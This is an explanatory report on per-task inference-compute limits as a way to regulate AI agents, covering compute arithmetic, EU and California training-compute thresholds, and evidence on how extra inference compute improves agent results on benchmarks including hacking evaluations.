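# Limits on inference compute per task as a way to bound what AI agents can do

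## Training compute, inference compute and what current rules count

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained AI model. The same model often does better work with more inference compute, because it can reason for longer, check itself or try a problem many times. A limit on inference compute per task would cap the computation anyone may use for a single goal. The compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and in California's law on frontier models apply instead to the computation used in training.

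### How a language model is made and run

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern of calculations. It takes in text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word, and for each possible next token it produces a probability. In pre-training the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the token that really came next would have scored higher. Post-training follows. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software reinforces whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of the AI company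 Anthropic.)

Running the model, or inference, normally doesn't change its parameters. The model computes one token, the software adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next token. A 750-word answer takes about a thousand rounds, and any reasoning the model writes out before answering requires additional rounds.

A model by itself only produces text. A scaffold is ordinary software that acts on that text. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and gives the result back to the model as new text. The scaffold can also store notes, restart a failed attempt, or launch more copies of the model and give each one part of the task. A model in a scaffold that pursues a goal over many steps is an agent. A chatbot's answer ends after a page or so, but an agent can keep working for as long as someone pays for the tokens.

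### Counting the operations

Compute is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the rate at which a chip performs them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP.

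Two approximations cover most purposes.

- Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token.
- Running costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

The factor of 2 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass, bringing the factor to 6. Only active parameters count because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rest require no operations.

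Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5×10^22 FLOP (6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12). A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion training tokens.

Running that larger model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If an agent works through a billion tokens on one task, the equivalent of 750 million words, it uses 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of 10^25. That is about a week's work for one A100 chip at its theoretical top speed, and longer in practice because chips seldom reach that speed. Pistillo and colleagues point out that inference summed over all the users of a popular model can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, but any single task still uses only a tiny fraction of the training compute.

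The approximation for inference compute omits the work the model does to refer back to earlier text for each new token. This work grows with the length of the text. It is small at a few thousand tokens but can rival the basic figure at several hundred thousand, depending on the model's design. Providers avoid some computation by storing and reusing intermediate results. The approximation also excludes computation an agent starts outside the model, such as a simulation or a database search. Finally, equal FLOP counts can require different amounts of hardware and electricity, because chips perform 8-bit operations faster than more precise 16-bit ones.

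Companies also seldom publish active-parameter counts, so outsiders have to estimate them. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), cut a guess for Anthropic's Opus 4.x models from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion. With 450 billion, the billion-token task would take 9×10^20 FLOP. Even a tenfold error in the original figure would leave the task at one five-thousandth of the EU threshold.

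### The thresholds in law

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this class if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

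Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but kept the threshold at 10^25, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is less clear whether the threshold will stay at 10^25. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

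Providers must include pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data) and the generation of synthetic training data in the EU's total for training compute. If a developer has a model write 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. Writing those samples is technically inference, but the same model doing the same calculation for a paying customer adds nothing to the total. Evaluations don't count either, nor do failed experiments whose results the developer discards.

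California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. He approved this compute threshold although, exactly a year before signing, he had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, with a message questioning whether the number of computations was the right basis for regulation at all. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk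 and need further legislation.

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN notes a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. By that figure, some of the year's leading models fall outside California's definition, regardless of how they are run.

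The United States no longer has a federal reporting threshold for training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. It had also required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity in FLOP/s. Heim and Koessler observe that this was a different kind of threshold, since a company can use such a cluster to run models as well as to train them.

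### Why regulators chose training compute

The case for training compute starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as the compute used to train it grows. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm. These links are loose, and Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy. They defend it mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, so a regulator can learn of a powerful model before it exists. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the developer's code. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Tests of what a model can do would track danger more closely, but nobody can run them on a model that hasn't been trained yet. Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold used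 only as a first filter, followed by closer examination to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Critics have long pointed to two weaknesses in training-compute thresholds. First, better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that, for language models, this progress is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. Second, some dangerous models are small. For example, when researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

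A third weakness emerged as training methods changed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute. The largest addition they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. By October 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) could cite a report that xAI had spent roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its model Grok 4. The broader counting rules in the EU and California account for that change, but not for compute spent after training.

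Heim and Koessler also argued that the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts training compute generally ends up with a less capable model. This argument holds if all developers use about as much compute to run their models, but fails if a developer can recover the lost capability by using more at run time.

### The gap that heavy inference opens

A developer can keep a model under the training compute threshold, give it much more compute for each request, and get the performance of a larger model that would have exceeded the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe this loophole in detail in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, and found that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the American order's accounted for it. Ord also lists it among the consequences of using more compute for inference.

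They also roughly quantify this tradeoff. Their baseline is the inference compute of a model whose developer has balanced its size against its training data in the usual way. With about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, training a model of P parameters takes 6 × P × 20P, or 120P², FLOP, and running it takes 2P FLOP per token. Inference compute per token therefore grows with the square root of training compute. A training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model of about 90 billion parameters that uses 1.8×10^11 FLOP per token, which is consistent with their round figure of 10^11.

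Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, from that baseline, a developer who raises inference compute by two or three orders of magnitude can cut training compute by about two orders of magnitude and keep the same performance. After that, the gains usually level off. Mathematics and coding are exceptions, where five or six orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute. Some of the evidence comes from repeated sampling, in which a model answers the same question many times and only the best answer counts.

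The obvious repair would be to add inference compute to the training total, and the arithmetic rules it out. The billion-token task adds 2×10^20 FLOP to a threshold of 10^25, which no regulator would notice. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a conversion instead. Regulators would work out how much extra training the extra inference is worth, and would treat the threshold as crossed if that much training would have crossed it. In their illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10^15 FLOP of inference where 10^11 would be the baseline. They value the excess at two orders of magnitude of training, so the model counts as a 10^26 one and passes the EU's threshold. (They call the excess three orders of magnitude. It is four.)

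The conversion is a sensible idea, but its baseline is questionable. Such a model uses about 10^11 FLOP per token, so 10^15 FLOP is enough for roughly 5,500 tokens, which is long but not extreme for a model that reasons before it replies. Read literally, the rule would cover a lot of everyday use. A billion-token task is also about nine orders of magnitude above the baseline, while the conversion's exchange rates stop at six.

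Pistillo and Villalobos note that extra inference makes every request more expensive, so developers may find it a costly way to avoid the law. They also note that in mathematics and coding, where extra inference can replace the most training compute, regulators would have to watch much smaller models. Hundreds of models had already passed 10^23 training operations when they wrote. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, whatever its training compute. But it would need to know what the model can do with a large inference budget, and someone would have to pay for the tests.

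A more basic mismatch is that training compute is a fixed property of the model, set by one company before release, while inference compute depends on whoever runs the model. The same model may use a thousand tokens on one person's question and a billion on another's project. A threshold attached to the model therefore has to assume some level of use in advance. A limit on compute per task would not need that assumption, and it might close the gap.

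## How agents turn extra compute into better results

The effect of a per-task compute limit depends on how agents would have used the compute it removes. They can use extra compute serially, to make a single attempt longer, or in parallel, to make separate attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites game-playing programs as the precedent for improving results with extra compute. IBM's Deep Blue examined over a hundred million chess positions a second during play. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo examined far fewer positions, even though Go is a harder game, because one trained network proposed promising moves and another scored the resulting positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was much weaker when it played without any search. Language models now show a similar pattern, and the quality of the scoring matters as much as the amount of search.

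### Making one attempt longer

The simplest use of extra compute is to let the model write more reasoning before it answers. The text serves as working memory in which the model can record an intermediate result, try a second method or recheck a doubtful step. According to Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), about 100 times as much inference compute commonly raises a model's score on a reasoning benchmark from 20% to 80%, though some models' scores level off sooner.

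An agent fixing a bug runs the program, reads the error message, edits the code and runs it again. Each round uses tokens, but it gives the model information it could not have produced by reasoning alone, such as whether the program runs.

Long runs eventually fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a common remedy, context compaction, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models, the model replaced the earlier turns with a summary and continued. The agent loses any details the summary omits unless it has saved them in a file. But it can compact the text repeatedly, so the size of the window no longer limits how much compute one attempt can use.

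McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit an answer, keep working and submit again, up to 999 times. In one condition the model learned only that its answer had been saved, and in the other it learned whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, the later submissions added 9.3 percentage points without correctness feedback and 25.2 with it. On the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 12.7 and 16.0 points. Even the gains without feedback are inflated, because a correct submission counted even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one.

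### Many attempts at the same task

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once is 63% in 100 tries and 99% in 459. Every 69 further tries halve the remaining chance of failure. When the success rate per try, p, is small, reaching 99% takes about 4.6/p tries, so a task with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times the compute.

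An agent that uses two million tokens per attempt can make 500 attempts with a billion tokens. If p = 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. A limit of 100 million tokens allows 50 attempts and cuts that chance to about 40%, and a limit of 10 million cuts it to 5%. A fixed limit would become less effective as models improve. If the next model succeeds on 10% of attempts, it would have a 99.5% chance of success within the 100-million-token limit.

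A limit on the length of each attempt would not change any of these figures. The attempts don't depend on one another, so an operator can run them in parallel or from several accounts, and each will look small on its own. To have any effect here, a limit has to cover the total compute across all the attempts.

Results over a whole set of tasks fall short of the formula because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose p is 2% for half the tasks in a set and zero for the rest. The average is still 1%, but 459 tries solve only half the tasks, and more tries add almost nothing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a real example, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has an average solve rate of 27% per try on a set of 128 maths problems. If the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The figure calculated from the measured rates is 61%, because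 the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Adding a different model helps less than one might hope, since models tend to get stuck on the same problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula, applied to an average success rate, gives an upper bound whenever attempts at a problem are correlated in this way. Under a common model of how difficulty varies, each halving of the share of unsolved problems multiplies the number of tries needed by a constant factor, whereas the formula would add a constant number. They also looked for correlation between attempts at a single problem. Across five separate sessions, a small model's success rate on any given problem varied hardly more than chance would produce. The formula can therefore describe one task quite well, but an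 operator seldom knows p in advance, and after 459 failures still can't be sure whether p is tiny or zero.

### Recognising a correct answer

If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, a batch of 459 contains about 4.6 correct answers on average. Picking one at random still gives only a 1% chance of being right, the same as a single attempt. Repeated attempts improve the result only if a person or program can pick out a correct answer.

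Iyengar writes success as the probability that a correct answer exists, times the probability that the checker selects it. Suppose the checker accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A given attempt then yields a correct, accepted answer with probability a = tp, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the operator submits one of the accepted answers at random, the chance of success after k attempts is

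(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k]

As k grows, the term in brackets approaches 1, so extra compute can raise the success rate only up to a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

The ceiling can be low. If p is again 1%, and the checker accepts every correct answer and only 1% of wrong ones, success never gets above about 50%. Wrong answers are 99 times as common as correct ones, so they make up about half of what the checker accepts. Reducing the false acceptances to 0.1% raises the ceiling to 91%. But on a harder task, where p is 0.01%, the ceiling is only 9% even with the better checker. Very large budgets therefore help little on very hard tasks unless the checker is nearly perfect.

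Where no checker exists, a common substitute is to take the answer the model gives most often. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. The vote had settled by about 64 tries. If the model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, more tries make the vote more likely to select that wrong answer.

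Learned selection methods have a similar problem. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 tries raised the share of hard problems with at least one correct answer from 60% to 69%, but the accuracy of the selected answer stayed near 38%. Adding more language models as judges doesn't always help either. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one maths benchmark fooled at least six of eight judges.

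More compute can also improve how well answers are checked. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a judging model selects better among long agent runs when it uses a finer scoring scale, repeats its evaluation and considers each criterion separately. A limit that counted only the compute for producing answers would miss the compute used for checking.

Agents gain most from extra compute on proofs, code and exploits because these can be checked unusually well. A proof assistant is a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) contrasts such a checker, which can certify a formally stated claim, with a learned reward model, which only predicts quality and may err more on some kinds of answer than others. Code comes with tests, though a finite set of tests can let a wrong program through. Iyengar confirmed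 on three coding benchmarks that false acceptances rise as the model writing the code becomes more capable. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It either gets into the system or doesn't, and an attacker can often try it on a private copy first.

By contrast, a plan for a laboratory experiment can only really be tested by carrying it out. A compute limit would therefore most affect checkable work. That includes hacking, but also much of the mathematics and software engineering that a regulator would presumably not want to restrict.

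### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A model working alone also has to recognise its own right answer, and sometimes it fails to. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled how long two open models reasoned about 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They added the word "Wait" when a model tried to finish early and forced an answer when the token budget ran out. The better model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, scored 28.2% with 500 tokens, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. From about 7,000 tokens onwards, more of its answers changed from right to wrong than the reverse. In one case it correctly counted 220 possibilities, then decided it had overcounted and changed its answer to 198.

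The final drop is worth about half a problem out of 60, so the levelling-off looks firmer to me than the decline would suggest.

 On another maths benchmark, accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens for easy problems and about 8,000 for the hardest.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found larger declines in accuracy on tasks they designed to elicit them. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less, and on standard arithmetic tests the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

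Extra reasoning is also less useful for questions of fact, since a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher settings with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 mini made up more facts when it reasoned for longer.

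In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) estimated how much accuracy models lose by continuing to reason after reaching a correct answer. They cut off the reasoning after each step and made the model answer. Stopping at the first correct answer raised accuracy by up to 21%, but this requires already knowing the correct answers. Ordinary early stopping saved tokens but did not eliminate the loss in accuracy.

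All these results come from small models or from models released in 2025 or earlier. They also concern only one way of using compute. An operator who finds that accuracy peaks at 12,000 tokens can stop there and use the remaining compute for separate attempts, tool use or checking, so overthinking is a poor substitute for a compute limit.

### Dividing the work among agents

An operator with a fixed compute budget has to choose between one long run and several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting the ten as a success if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. Splitting helped less on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, perhaps because a short attempt may end before making much progress. The average score there rose only from 62.5%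 to 65.3%, and splitting overtook the single run only at a total of 9 to 10 million tokens.

Newer models gained less from splitting their compute among several short runs. Three of them, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, although that comparison used only 12 problems. If the trend holds, limiting the length of each run would reduce newer models' performance more than older models', even with no limit on total compute.

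A team of agents combines depth with breadth. The agents can work on separate parts of the task, share what they find, and check each other's results. Each agent has its own context window, so the team can keep more material in view than a single agent could. But the team also uses tokens on messages and on having several agents read the same background.

Adding agents doesn't guarantee a proportional gain. Iyengar cites studies in which results depended on the number of agents, their diversity and the scaffold. Bay and Yearick illustrate how much diversity matters with a study of nine different models that acted as judges. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the standard correction for correlated samples, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), nine judges with that correlation r are equivalent to about two independent ones.

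### Beyond the compute used in training

How much a model gains from extra compute may depend on how much it used in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) considers a model that never used more than 100,000 reasoning tokens on a task during reinforcement learning. In one case, its performance improves up to 100,000 tokens but is no better at a million. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were like this. In the other case, performance keeps improving at a million tokens or even a billion. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and thinks AI companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

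The definition needs a reference point that a single outlier task can't shift. If one training task used 10^21 FLOP and all the others used 10^17, the model would have learned little about working at the higher level. Tillman therefore sets the reference point, N, so that 99% of the training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than N. Two measures describe what happens beyond N.

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If gains end at 20 times N, the ceiling is 20.
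- The slope compares the gains beyond N with those that the earlier trend predicts. Let f be the curve fitted to performance below N. At a larger amount of compute C, the slope is the number m for which f(N) + m × [f(C) − f(N)] equals the actual performance.

For example, suppose a model scores 50% with a compute budget of N, and the earlier trend predicts 70% at ten times N. If it scores 60%, the slope there is 0.5, because the score rose by half as much as predicted. A slope of 1 would mean that the trend continued unchanged, and a slope of 0 would mean that the extra compute didn't improve the score.

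Tillman suspects that many ceilings are 1,000 to 1,000,000 times N, or don't exist. Outsiders can't easily test this, because companies don't publish how much compute their training tasks used. Tillman expects the highest ceilings in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where partial progress is easy to recognise, which fits the evidence on checking. Compute extrapolation concerns methods that the model learned in training, so even a model that can't extrapolate in this way can benefit from 459 separate attempts and a good checker.

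If a model lacks compute extrapolation, a limit somewhat above N would barely restrict users, but it would add little protection beyond stopping mass repetition. A model that has it can use budgets above N to do things that training hardly exercised and that safety tests on smaller budgets would miss, which is why Tillman warns that extrapolation makes dangerous-capability tests much harder. A limit at the largest budget evaluators have tried would at least keep users within the tested range.

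### More effort or a bigger task

A large compute bill may mean only that the task was large. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes this point in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, which measures the cost of the AI's work as a percentage of what a human would charge for the same task. If a person charges $100 an hour, an agent that does a one-hour task for $5 costs 5% of the human price. If the agent does a 40-hour task for $200, it uses 40 times the compute but still costs 5%. Redwood uses the term "inference scaling" only for gains that come from raising that percentage, such as spending $2,000 on the 40-hour task to get a better result.

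Redwood expects a model's cost to grow roughly in line with task length at first, until, past some point, each further gain requires disproportionately more compute. Better models are cheaper at a given length, and their costs stay proportional up to longer tasks. Redwood's charts illustrate this with invented data. In Redwood's judgement, most progress in 2025 came from better models rather than from higher spending relative to humans, except for the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably owed a lot to heavy inference. As a simple test, a reader suggested checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate.

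The same ceiling would affect the two kinds of spending differently. In the proportional range, which includes ordinary large projects, a ceiling ten times lower would limit agents to tasks a tenth as long. For easily checked work beyond that range, Redwood imagines that every eightfold increase in compute might double the time horizon. At that rate, a ceiling ten times lower would cut the horizon by only about half.

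A regulator could try to avoid restricting large ordinary projects by setting the ceiling as a fraction of what it would cost to have a person do the task. That requires estimating how long the task would take a person, and nobody knows how long it would take to prove an open conjecture or find an undiscovered software flaw.

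## What very large runs have achieved

### From o3 to the current ARC-AGI scores

In December 2024, OpenAI had the ARC Prize Foundation test an early version of its o3 model at two very different levels of compute. The foundation is a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks called ARC-AGI. In the first benchmark, each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids, and the solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored only 5%.

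ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 private puzzles:

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

A sample is a separate attempt at the puzzle. Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra compute went into more attempts of about the same length. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 arrived at a final answer from them.

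With 172 times the compute, o3 got about half as many puzzles wrong (12.5% instead of 24.3%). On a public set of 400 puzzles that people find straightforward, it still missed about 9% with 1,024 samples per puzzle. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would cost about $5. The dollar figures for o3 are less certain than the token counts, because ARC Prize has twice recalculated them from the list prices of related models.

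OpenAI released a different o3 model in April 2025, and customers could not give it as much compute. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. OpenAI had also changed the training, so the smaller compute budget may explain only part of the drop.

Leading models now solve nearly all of the original puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 98.5%. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, scored 89.0%, slightly more than o3 scored with 1,024 samples. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, the released o3 scored below 3% and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%.

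The third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. GPT-6.2 has scored 100% on it, and ARC Prize has published detailed costs for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000 in a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. In ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, Astra's best score was 62.7%, for $26,000. Both costs cover the whole set of games. If the set has 55 games, the number ARC Prize gave when it tested an earlier model, the 99.9% result cost about $340 per game.

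In the standard scaffold, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,000 at maximum effort. It cost less at maximum effort because more reasoning about each move let it finish the games in fewer moves, with fewer calls to the model. On tasks like these, capping the reasoning in each response could increase total compute.

The scaffold still makes a large difference. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gets its 100% only with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. In the standard scaffold it gets 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. Retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the score of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Comparisons of models or budgets therefore have to hold the scaffold fixed.

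### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), did hold it fixed. They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without.

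These six models worked on software, mathematics, medicine and general expert questions. For hacking, the researchers reused data that AISI had collected under a very similar procedure, in which models always received feedback on success. Ten models had attempted 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a network. Both groups included Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026.

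The token budgets include both input and output tokens. In the table, "usual budget" means the largest budget that published evaluations commonly allow, and gains are in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap in the study | Gain above the usual budget | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
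| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Some, with no clear pattern |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | Two with feedback, one without |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
| Capture the flag (hacking) | – | 50 million | – | – | All ten |
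| The Last Ones (hacking) | – | 100 million | – | – | Three of five |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that larger budgets would add little to scores on the two software benchmarks, but the TerminalBench figures can be read differently. The study's cap was only 37% above the usual budget, so a gain of 1.3 points is quite fast. If that rate continued, a tenfold increase in budget would add about 9 points, as the fifth column shows. SWE-Bench Pro does look flat, since nearly doubling its budget added only 0.3 points. FrontierMath had the largest gain per tenfold increase, but that figure is also the least certain, because with only 12 problems the margin of error is almost as large as the gain.

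A curve counts as still improving if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is at least one point per tenfold increase in budget. This is a low bar, since a gain of about 0.3 points from that doubling is enough to meet it.

HealthBench is the clearest case of compute not helping. Models respond to conversations about health, and another model marks the responses against criteria written by doctors. All six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Giving them 10 million tokens, about 600 times as much, added 0.3 points. An agent can't test its advice on a patient, which fits the wider pattern of compute helping most where answers are easy to check. McFadyen and colleagues also note that the models may lack the necessary knowledge, the marking may not reflect further improvement, or the scaffold may suit the task badly.

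Resubmission raised HealthBench results, mostly within the first three submissions. But models often replaced a good response with a worse one, so scoring by the first or last submission removed more of the gain on HealthBench than on any other benchmark.

On some benchmarks, performance levelled off before runs reached the token cap. The scaffold stopped a run when a separate model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. At least 92% of unsuccessful runs on HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro ended this way, so a higher cap would have changed little unless the agent was also made to try something new. On TerminalBench, more than a third of unsuccessful runs used their whole token budget, which is another reason to expect further gains from a larger one.

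### Hacking and the time horizon

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its capture-the-flag hacking exercises were solved only by agents with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some required up to 50 million. The latest models scored even higher with 100 million or more. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

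AISI also calculated how the token budget changes a model's time horizon at an 80% success rate. For the most capable models, the horizon on narrow hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, so it doubled with each roughly threefold increase in tokens. In Redwood Research's invented example, by contrast, doubling the horizon took eight times the compute.

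The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress. AISI had earlier estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the horizon on these exercises doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so each doubling takes about five-eighths as long. A regulator that set a limit using tests at 2.5 million tokens would underestimate both what current models could do and how fast new models were improving.

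### Tokens and human working time

Longer tasks need more tokens, and AISI has tried to measure how many more. It took 78 of its own hacking exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. For each task it recorded the fewest tokens that any tested agent had needed to solve it, and compared that figure with the time a skilled person would take. The results roughly follow a power law:

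tokens needed = c × (human time)^b

Here c is a constant and the exponent b is between about 0.7 and 1.0, depending on the data and the fit. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens if b is 1, and about five times as many if b is 0.7. Because the analysis uses the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task, AISI thinks the trend mainly reflects how much work a task requires, and to a lesser extent how many tokens agents waste.

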